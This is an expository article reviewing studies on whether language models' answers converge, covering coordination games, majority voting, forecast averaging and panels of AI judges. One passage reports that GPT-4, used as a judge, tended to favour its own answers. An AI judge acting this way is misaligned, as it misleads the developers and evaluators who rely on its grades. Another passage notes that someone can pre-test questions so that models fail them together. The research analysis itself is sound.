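Using models from different developers seems to add little variety. Five Llama models were 0.44 apart on the unusual-uses test, practically the same distance as between models from different developers, although five models are too few to detect a small difference. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) had 12 models from four providers respond to about a hundred published papers in materials science and biology, with tasks that included proposing new hypotheses. Answers from different providers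 had a similarity of 0.64, nearly as high as repeated answers from one model. Newer models do not appear to give more varied answers either. The 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues sampled, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average similarity of 0.805 between repeated answers, about what the original study reported for older models.

### Proposed causes

Jiang and colleagues did not test why models converge. Wenger suspects the cause is overlap in the models' training text, according to heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*. This would fit the river metaphor, which is common in human writing, but it is a conjecture. Another conjecture is that models increasingly learn from each other's output. Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024), from Wenger's research group, points out that text written by models ends up online, where developers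 collect it to train the next ones.

Training on human preferences has more evidence behind it. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Even if people like ten metaphors equally well, the reward model may score the river slightly above the others, and training then pushes the language model towards the river.

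Jiang and colleagues checked part of this account using Infinity-Chat's 31,250 human annotations, which comprise 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons between two answers, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores tracked the human ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally, and also where people disagreed with one another. The first result is weaker than it looks, because correlations tend to shrink when the range of scores is narrower. But it is consistent with reward models scoring answers differently when people find them equally good.

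Schaeffer and colleagues cite a direct experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2024), in which training with human feedback made a model's output less diverse than training on example answers alone. That explains why one model repeats itself, but different models would converge on the same answer only if different developers' preferences or reward models also leaned the same way, or if preference training amplified a favourite that the models had already picked up from shared text. Comparing models from several developers before and after preference training would help to separate these explanations.

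### Schelling's games played by language models

The models in these studies gave similar answers even though they had no reason to agree. Many of the systems that rely on agreement also pay for it, which turns each question into one of Schelling's coordination games. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reason to agree adds to the similarity. The study put 12 open questions, such as "name a colour" or "name a city in the world", to 16 models and 301 people. One group of people only had to give a valid answer, a second earned a bonus for matching a randomly chosen partner, and a third earned a bonus for differing from one. The models received the same three tasks as instructions, 50 times per question, with no communication and no memory of earlier answers.

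The researchers merged spelling variants and synonyms, then counted how often a random pair gave exactly the same answer. This method avoids the problems of similarity scores.

| Task | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match the other | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from the other | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Two different models matched more often without trying to agree than two people did when paid to agree. Copies of the same model matched even more often. The pairs of models that matched most often by default also tended to match most often when told to agree.

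However, the models changed their answers when they had to match. They answered 1 only 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match. The letter *e*, the most common in English text, went from the fifth most common answer to half of all answers. This is close to what Schelling's students did with Grand Central, so one can't predict a model's paid answer just by asking it the same question without payment. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy, or another person, made little difference on average. A higher temperature lowered the match rate, but models still matched more often than people even at extreme settings.

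Copies of a model have more trouble when they need to do different things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games against copies of themselves, telling each one that its opponent ran the same model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in nearly all the two-player games. Several smaller open models did well when the players had to choose the same action, but ended near the worst possible result when they had to choose different ones. The smaller models also did much worse in games with four to six players, which Gemini and GPT did not play.

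Copies also coordinate better than mixed groups when coordination is risky. In a *stag hunt* game, players do best if they all cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays it safe. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a group from four model families never cooperated without communication, while models from one family did so 52.2% of the time. Since a safe choice was available, the mixed group may have failed out of caution rather than because its members had different focal points.

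Models and people can also find different answers obvious. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reused multiple-choice coordination questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A mixed group of seven open models coordinated about as well as the people on the Amsterdam questions but less well on the Nottingham ones. On one question about prizes, two people trying to match did so 87% of the time, mostly by choosing money. Two models matched 54% of the time, and they chose chocolate most often. On another question, people guessing a partner's choice of year mostly picked 2000, while many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number on the list.

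Groups of models from a single family coordinated better than the mixed group, but more reasoning did not help. When one model reasoned more, it often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options between runs, which limited how many matches this produced. If reporters all received the same list in the same order, the first option would be an obvious focal point.

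### How much agreement proves

Paying reporters for matching answers is supposed to make them look at the evidence. This assumes that they could not easily agree without it, and the match rates above show how far that holds. Suppose that two reporters who check the facts agree 80% of the time (an invented figure), and that two who don't check agree as often as in the matching task. Two people would then be 2.6 times as likely to agree if they checked as if they did not (0.80/0.31). A ratio of 1 would mean that agreement is no evidence of checking. The ratio would be 1.5 for two different models (0.80/0.53) and 1.1 for two copies of the same model (0.80/0.72).

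Sharing a model weakens the incentive to check as well as the evidence a match provides. If both checked, two people would raise their chance of being paid by 49 percentage points, but two copies would raise theirs by only eight, which may not be enough to justify the work. The numbers will differ for real questions of fact, because yes-or-no questions are easier to match on by luck and obscure ones may have no obvious default answer. But a system designer who uses the 31% from human experiments as the agreement to expect without evidence will overestimate how much evidence a match between two models provides.

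## Polling models when no one can check the answer

A simple poll of language models takes the most common answer, without paying anyone for matching, and relies on that answer being right more often than a single answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, *self-consistency*. The method randomly samples many solutions from a model, each with its reasoning written out before the answer, and chooses the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues expected sound reasoning to reach the same answer by several routes and faulty reasoning to go wrong in different ways.

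With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM model solved 74.4% of the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K test, up from 56.5% when it gave a single answer by choosing the most likely word at each step. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need some commonsense reasoning, its accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The procedure achieved these gains without checking any answers. Weighting each solution by the probability PaLM assigned to it brought no further gain, because those probabilities were about the same for right and wrong solutions.

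Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Consensus is Not Verification* that polling does not make models more truthful on questions that no program can check. The ICML 2026 machine-learning conference lists the study as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*.

### Five ways to count the votes

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues polled five open models: Google's Gemma-3-4B, two GPT-oss models from OpenAI and two Qwen models from Alibaba. They asked questions with two possible answers: 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 commonsense scenarios from Com2Sense, 35 expert-level problems from Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 forecasting questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended. The researchers knew the right answers and used them for scoring, but not for counting votes.

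For each question, every model gave 25 samples of each type of response: a plain answer, an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100, and a prediction of how many language models would say yes. Pooling the five models gave a mixed crowd of 125 votes. The study compared five rules:

- Majority vote picks the answer with the most votes.
- Highest confidence picks the answer that came with the highest stated confidence.
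- Confidence-weighted vote counts each vote in proportion to its stated confidence.
- Prediction-weighted vote counts each vote in proportion to the popularity that the model predicted for that answer.
- Surprisingly popular picks the answer that got more votes than the respondents predicted.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) designed the last rule, in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, for questions that most people get wrong. Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if it were not the capital and 90% would say yes if it were, and that everyone knows these two percentages but not which one applies. Most people say yes in both cases, so a majority vote can't show which is true.

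Suppose also that both cases seem equally likely at first, and that people treat their own inclination as evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone who votes yes puts the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and so predicts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% yes votes. Someone who votes no puts it at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and predicts 66%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. Only 60% vote yes, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct.

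The rule needs an informed minority who have evidence that the majority lacks and who expect others to lack it. Human crowds often contain such people. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting, and 48% fewer on the state capitals.

Repeated samples from one model contain no such minority. The "yes" and "no" samples come from the same network and differ only by the random draw. The rule then mostly measures how well the model predicts its own votes. It also can't overturn a unanimous vote, because no prediction can exceed 100%.

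A group of different models could in principle include an informed minority. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proves that, on average, the correct answer's share of the votes exceeds an equal share by at least as much as it exceeds the share the rule compares it with, which is the predicted one. Ai and colleagues calculated each model's prediction from how often the models' answers matched on other questions. Their proof assumes that the models' answers are independent once the truth is fixed and that the models do no worse than guessing. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people.

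### Results

None of the five rules did consistently better than a single sample. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the crowds made from one model at a temperature of 1.

| Rule | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Forecasts | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 72 | 64 | 51 | 20 |
| Majority vote | 74 | 46 | 50 | 19 |
| Highest confidence | 72 | 48 | 52 | 16 |
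| Confidence-weighted | 74 | 46 | 51 | 16 |
| Prediction-weighted | 72 | 44 | 49 | 19 |
| Surprisingly popular | 74 | 50 | 50 | 19 |

No rule did best on all four sets of questions with the mixed crowd of 125 votes either, though some helped on one set. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the plurality answer, the one with the most votes, in only 2.9% of the 1,575 combinations of model and question.

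The models' stated confidence tracked agreement with other samples almost as closely as it tracked accuracy. Models also predicted vote shares much better than they predicted which answers were correct. Weighting votes by confidence or predicted popularity therefore mostly adds weight to the answer that already has the most votes.

These results rule out a large and reliable gain, but not a small one. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of one model's majority vote is roughly 15 to 20 points wide, so a true improvement of three points could easily go unnoticed.

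The Com2Sense column needs more caution, and I would not treat it as evidence that voting does harm. For three of the four models in it, the majority vote scored about 24 points below the average single sample. A gap that large is possible only if the wrong answer won many of the votes by a fairly small margin, and close votes should often change when new samples are drawn. Yet the plurality answer on Com2Sense changed in only 1.5% of cases, the lowest rate of the four sets. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which may come from how the software read the replies.

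### Agreement about random strings

Models might agree because they have learned the same facts and misconceptions. To remove this explanation, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues wrote 10,000 prompts with no correct answer. Each prompt showed 32 random characters and told the model to choose A, B, C or D.

Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If both models used the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they matched on 51% of the strings instead of 25%. A general preference for one letter would not raise kappa, because the chance level already accounts for how often each model picks each letter. So the two models must have responded similarly to individual strings.

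Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to shared inductive biases, tendencies that come from how the models are built and trained, rather than shared knowledge. A simpler mechanism could account for part of it. If the strings used all 94 visible keyboard characters, about three quarters of them contained at least one capital A, B, C or D. Two models that tend to pick a letter that appears in the string would often match. They would still be agreeing without knowledge, but this would not show that they share deeper habits of reasoning. Leaving the four letters out of the strings would test this explanation.

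The 0.35 figure is also the highest for any pair of models, so it isn't typical. The test does show that models can agree when none of them has any evidence.

### Ignorance and question selection

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call the forecasts their clearest negative test, because voting should have helped if the crowd contained hidden expertise. But single samples were right only about half the time. Under Condorcet's theorem, if each voter is right half the time, the majority is also right half the time, even when the voters are fully independent. No rule found any expertise in the forecasts, but this result can't show that correlated errors were the reason, because the models may have had no useful information about those events.

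The results on Humanity's Last Exam look more dramatic. As a diagnostic, the researchers inverted the surprisingly popular rule, so that it chose the answer with fewer votes than predicted. The inverted rule was right 80% of the time, or on 28 of the 35 questions. (An appendix to the paper says that the normal rule "yields large gains" on this exam, which contradicts both this result and the paper's own table.)

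The way the exam was made explains much of this. Its makers tested candidate questions on leading models of the time and kept those that the models failed. This leaves many yes-or-no questions whose obvious answer is wrong, so almost any rule that goes against the majority will do well. Reversing each model's majority vote would have scored between 71% and 91%, without any predictions about other models. On BoolQ, whose makers didn't select questions that models failed, the same reversal would be right only about a quarter of the time.

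The selection of questions is also evidence that models' errors are correlated. The exam's makers screened the questions using models other than the five in this study. If models erred independently, questions that one group had failed would be no harder than usual for another group. Instead, the five new models were wrong about 80% of the time, far more often than a coin toss would be. Some of this overlap probably comes from misleading wording or mistakes in the answer key, which would affect every model, but a vote cannot remove those errors either.

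### The yes-or-no format

When a question has only two options, every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. In that respect, two-option questions are the least favourable setting for polling, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable.

The prompts also asked for just yes or no, with no reasoning first. As Fortuna and Bertalanič found, models that answer directly gain almost nothing from more votes, whereas two models that reasoned first gained several points. They also derived a limit on how far voting can change accuracy. If samples are right on question $k$ with probability $p_k$, an unlimited majority vote raises or lowers accuracy on that question by the smaller of $p_k$ and $1-p_k$. That amount is never more than $2p_k(1-p_k)$. Averaging over all the questions gives

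$$|\text{change in accuracy}| \le 2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)(1-\rho)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average accuracy of a single sample and $\rho$ the correlation between samples. The models that answered directly had an average $\rho$ of 0.81, and the two that reasoned first had 0.66. For a model that is right 72% of the time, the average on BoolQ, the limit is about 8 points in the first case and 14 in the second. In practice the changes were much smaller than the limit.

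One of the two models that reasoned first was GPT-oss-20B, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested. Its majority vote on BoolQ was 6 points more accurate than its single samples, the largest gain of the five models, and its plurality answers changed most often with temperature. Voting on yes-or-no questions probably helps more when models reason before they answer. One model on 100 questions is weak evidence for this, but PaLM's gain on StrategyQA supports it too.

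The five models are also from 2025 or earlier, and the smallest is tiny by current standards. Newer models know more, so repeating the study with them would probably give higher scores for both single samples and votes. It is harder to predict whether the gap between the two would grow.

### Why votes help in mathematics

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues write that voting succeeds in mathematics because checkers can filter out wrong answers. That explains why methods that use a checker succeed, but self-consistency doesn't use one. It works because right answers to a calculation match, while wrong answers often differ from one another.

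Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten numbers. Each wrong number gets 7% of the votes, so the right answer wins easily. On a yes-or-no question, the right answer would lose 30% to 70%, because every error would be a vote for the same wrong answer.

In Bay and Yearick's log of competition problems, the small Llama model's most common answer was right 45% of the time, while a single sample was right about 27% of the time. Its answers to a typical problem were as varied as if it had split its votes evenly among 13 candidates. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 77% to 87% and that of Llama-3-70B from 93% to 97%.

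Wrong answers can cluster in mathematics too. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 200 samples for each of 128 problems from the MATH test and looked at the problems on which the most common answer was wrong. Between 65% and 87% of the wrong samples, depending on the model, gave that same answer. On AIME, a harder competition, the share was 20% to 63%. These figures cover only the cases in which the vote failed, and a wrong answer usually needs many votes to come first, so we can infer little from them about how wrong answers are distributed when the vote succeeds.

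The same reasoning applies to a panel of different models. A panel agrees unanimously on a wrong answer only if every model fails and all of them fail in the same way. *LLMs as a Jury* gives a formula for the probability of this among $M$ models:

$$P(\text{all agree on one wrong answer}) = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $s$ is the probability that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. The product is the probability that all the models are wrong. For four models with $a = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this probability is 27%. If 80% of errors fall on the tempting answer, all four models agree on it 11% of the time. If 20% do, they agree on it 0.04% of the time. The models are equally accurate and equally correlated in both cases, so the difference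 is entirely due to how much their wrong answers scatter.

For the study's four models, the measured rate was zero on the 60 AIME problems and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with up to ten options per question. It was 4.0% on a set of olympiad problems, slightly above the rate on graduate-level science questions, so the rate was not consistently lower in mathematics than in other subjects.

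*LLMs as a Jury* also used the four models' answers to choose among 12 solutions written by one of them. On the olympiad problems, the chosen solution was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions. On the science questions, the panel was only 2.6 points better, which could be due to chance. All the methods scored unusually low on these questions for models of this strength, so something in the set-up may have lowered the scores.

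### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models, mostly newer than those in the polling study, on 305 questions about Colombian law. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the correct answer is among the models' answers, but that no rule can find it without labelled data.

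At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if 15 reporters guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7%. The 98.4% therefore can't show how much knowledge a better rule could recover. The models clearly know a good deal of Colombian law, because their individual scores are far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The study also compared only a vote in which every model counts equally. Ai and colleagues show that if models' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, the best rule gives a model of accuracy $x$ the weight

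$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

where $K$ is the number of options. Gemini 3.1 Pro would get a weight of 3.4, and Command R, the weakest model at 57.7%, would get 1.4. The real errors were far from independent, so the best weights would probably favour the strongest models more than this.

Measuring a model's accuracy normally requires questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues also offer methods that estimate accuracy from how often the models agree. They report that these methods beat majority voting in all their tests, which included a large multiple-choice test and data from a maternal health programme. This result is more hopeful than that of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. But such methods could fail when weak models share errors, because those models would often agree and so appear reliable.

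An equal vote may still be a sensible choice for someone with no labelled data. In the Colombian study, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and picking Gemini in advance would have required some evidence that it was the best.

Unanimous agreement was more informative than the overall vote. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, and all were wrong on five. A unanimous answer was therefore right at least 95% of the time, even if the models all chose the same wrong option on each of those five. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* suggests that agreement may be a warning that a question needs further checking, but on these questions nearly all such warnings would have been false alarms.

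On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the majority was usually wrong. The main difference is that the exam's makers chose questions that models fail, whereas law students and a legal team wrote the legal questions to test knowledge of the law. How much a consensus proves therefore depends partly on who chooses the questions. Someone who chooses the question and can profit from a wrong verdict can test questions on the same models first and submit one they get wrong.

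## Averaging numerical estimates and forecasts from several models

A vote needs a fixed list of answers, so when reporters give numbers, such as a price or the probability of an election result, people usually combine them by taking the mean or median. A vote treats all wrong answers alike, however close they are to the truth, but each error shifts a mean in proportion to its size. Errors in opposite directions offset each other in the mean, as in Galton's ox contest, while errors that the reporters share remain.

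Suppose each of $N$ models misses the truth $\theta$ by a shared bias $\mu$, plus an error that varies from question to question with variance $\sigma^2$ and has correlation $\rho$ between any two models. The variance formula used earlier for votes then gives the expected squared error of the mean estimate $\bar x$:

$$E\left[(\bar x-\theta)^2\right] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

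Adding models shrinks only the last part, $(1-\rho)/N$. In a made-up example, several models estimate the cost of building projects. Their estimates are 10% too high on average, and the rest of the error has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the mean estimate, in percentage points.

| Models | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.6$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
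| 1 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 19.3 | 21.6 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 18.4 | 21.4 |

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) takes a second formula from earlier work on neural networks. For any single question, the squared error of the mean equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their answers around the mean. If two models give 60% and 90% to an event that then happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The variance of their forecasts is 0.0225, so the mean forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625.

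So the mean always does at least as well as the average member. This follows from algebra and would be true even of random numbers, so it isn't evidence that a crowd is wise. The second model alone would have scored 0.01. A more useful test is whether the crowd beats its best member, or at least a member that someone could have picked in advance.

### Twelve models and 925 people

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known favourable result in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*. They put 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament to 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each model forecast each question three times, and the researchers compared the median of all these forecasts with the median forecast of the tournament's 925 human participants.

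The measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The models' median forecast scored 0.20, significantly better than the 50% baseline, and the human median scored 0.19. The difference between the two crowds was not significant (p = 0.85).

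Finding no difference on only 31 questions is weak evidence that there is none. The reported spread of the scores gives a 95% confidence interval from the models being about 0.07 better than the people to about 0.09 worse. The models beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.05, so the people could have beaten the models by more than that and the test would probably have missed it. Schoenegger and colleagues also tested for equivalence, but could exclude only differences larger than 0.08, a margin they describe as wide.

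The crowd also scored worse than its best member, GPT-4, which scored 0.15 alone, though it beat nine of the 12 models. The study doesn't report the correlation between the models' errors, but they shared an upward bias. The forecasts averaged 57%, while only 45% of the events happened. By the formula above, a bias of 12 points adds about 0.015 to the Brier score of a mean forecast, however many models contribute.

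In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also leaned towards "yes", overestimating its probability by 7 to 14 percentage points on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, because both are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the unpredictability of the events, which choosing different models can't remove.

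### Models that already know the outcome

Schoenegger and colleagues asked about events that had not happened yet. Because waiting for outcomes is slow, many studies instead use questions that have already resolved, and the answers may be in a model's training text. This *contamination* makes a group of models look better at forecasting than it is. If the models' training ended at different dates, some can recall outcomes that others can't, and averaging their answers pools that recall, which is then mistaken for forecasting skill.

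Even a vague memory of the outcome can greatly reduce a forecast's squared error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a contaminated forecast as an honest one that has moved a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome, which lowers the squared error by a fraction $w(2-w)$. If an honest forecast would be 40% and the event happened, moving halfway gives 70%, and the squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09.

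*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Douven asked 15 models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On the first 208 questions, many of which had resolved before some models' training ended, the mean forecast scored 0.266 (lower is better), narrowly beating the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.273. A constant forecast of 50% would have beaten both.

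On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended, the mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. The mean was also no better than chance at giving true statements higher probabilities than false ones.

Douven got better results from two rules fitted to the outcomes of 160 older questions and tested on the 94 clean ones. A logistic regression, which gives each model a weight, scored 0.241 and a small neural network scored 0.264, both better than any individual model.

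Most of that improvement needed no models, since answering 50% every time would have lowered the score from 0.313 to 0.25. The regression lowered it by only another 0.009, to 0.241. But the regression gave a random true statement a higher probability than a random false one 63% of the time, so the forecasts contained some information that the plain mean had lost.

Douven argues that the learned rules work by exploiting differences between the models' errors. The regression gave larger weights to models whose errors were less like the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), and the weights had almost no relation to accuracy. With 15 models, that correlation could still be chance. The rules may work as much by keeping forecasts close to 50% as by exploiting differences in errors. A formula that used only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts scored 0.243, and its output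 always stays between 27% and 73%.

It is unclear how much of the drop on clean questions is due to contamination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training ended and 44% of the later ones. But models also legitimately know more about the months just before that date than about the months after it. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training ended, and four of them still did clearly better on the earlier of these questions. Stale knowledge probably explains some of the gap that Douven measured.

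Choosing questions that have already resolved can reveal the answers even to a model that has not memorized the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a set of questions that had resolved by January 2024, one of which asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. Asking about events whose outcomes are not yet known, as Schoenegger and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

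### Estimates of unknown quantities

Probability forecasts lie between 0 and 1, which limits how widely their errors can vary. Answers to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city, have no such limit. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 15 open models answered 529 such questions. The study measured errors in powers of ten and combined answers by the geometric mean, so that a guess ten times too high offsets one ten times too low.

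Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Teams of 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent answers that were unbiased on each question would have reduced it by at least 74%. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, switching at around two million. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their shared error did not change.

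A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of just one of them. But the mixture was not clearly better than the best of the five, and none of the 4,928 mixtures in the study clearly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. The error of a five-model mixture depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were.

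A short calculation shows why the best member is so hard to beat. Take two models without bias, and let the weaker one's typical error be $r$ times the better one's. Their mean has a smaller squared error than the better model only if

$$r^2 + 2\rho r < 3$$

With independent errors, the weaker model can be up to 73% worse and still help. That limit falls to 24% when the error correlation is $\rho = 0.59$, and to 5% when $\rho = 0.9$.

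Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, report better results for estimates from photographs. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B guessed the weights of people and small objects and the prices of products, using 100 images of each kind. The median of the three models' guesses was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses, and it had the lowest average relative error across the tasks. Single models sometimes did better on a particular task, but none did so consistently. Raising the temperature to get more varied guesses did not help significantly.

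Talebirad and colleagues assumed that the models' errors were nearly uncorrelated and did not measure the correlation. In one of their examples, two models guess a person's weight too low and the third guesses too high, which is when a median helps most. The 68% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the median of three guesses is never the worst of them. The price task had only three guesses per image. If all three always erred in the same direction, their errors would not cancel, but the median would still always come second, and a third of the guesses would be closer to the truth. The reported shares were 31% and 29%, only slightly lower. Adding the product's title to the prompt helped far more, cutting the median's relative error from 88% to 45%.

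### Where averaging helped

Averaging repeated answers from one model helps when those answers vary a lot. In the Fermi study, the largest gain from repetition was 21.7%, for a model guessing the number of objects in a container. Errors within one model were least correlated on that task. Repetition seems to help stronger models less. In *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of predictions about household economic behaviour, averaging two predictions from Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol changed the error on numerical questions by less than 0.5%. Averaging 16 predictions from small open Qwen models reduced their error by 2% to 13%.

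Averaging forecasts from different models works well when the models are similarly accurate but make different errors. Aitchison and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one, on 113 tournament questions. The best team used two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was third in accuracy, but replacing it lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so alike. The researchers chose and scored the best team on the same questions and give no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gains.

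Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They took 70 model set-ups from ForecastBench, which collects forecasts before the outcomes are known, and sorted them into 16 groups that had answered the same questions. They combined the forecasts of 1,121 pairs of models, leaving out the best model in each group. The simple mean was at least as good as both members in 66% of the pairs, but it matched the group's best model in only 6%. Weights learned from other questions with known outcomes raised those figures to 96% and 28%. The weights did not have to add up to one, so they could also correct a shared lean towards "yes", which a simple mean preserves. Combining five models was little better than combining two.

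A plain average is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who has several models of similar quality and no way to tell which is best. Learned weights can do better, but they require past questions with known answers. Forecasters eventually get those answers, while people who use models to grade essays or compare chatbot replies often never do.

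## Panels of AI judges

Developers of language models need to grade far more answers than people can read, so they often use another model to grade them. Such an *AI judge* may mark an answer right or wrong, score it, or pick the better of two. In a *judge panel*, several models grade the same item, and the developers combine the grades by taking a vote or an average.

Many researchers relied on GPT-4 as their only judge when *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using panels instead. GPT-4 was expensive and tended to favour its own answers. The paper's panel had three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and cost seven to eight times less to run. The table shows how well the judges agreed with people, measured by Cohen's kappa on three sets of factual questions. For Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors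 vote on chatbots' replies, the measure is the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and the visitors' ranking.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The main comparison was with GPT-4, not with the average judge as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* describes it, though the results also list every member. The panel beat GPT-4 on all four tests, but its lead over its best member was small, and Haiku alone did slightly better on HotpotQA. No member was the best on every test.

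Part of GPT-4's weakness came from its prompt. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The judges of factual questions also had reference answers, so they didn't need to be able to answer the questions correctly. A panel without reference answers depends much more on its members' ability to do so.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, without giving them reference answers. For sentence pairs from two collections, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For a third collection, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions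 on Natural Language Inference*, had gathered 100 human labels for every item. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each collection and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority.

The last column of the table covers 1,000 items from RewardBench. In each, a judge picks the better of two chatbot replies, one of which is already labeled as better.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
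|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
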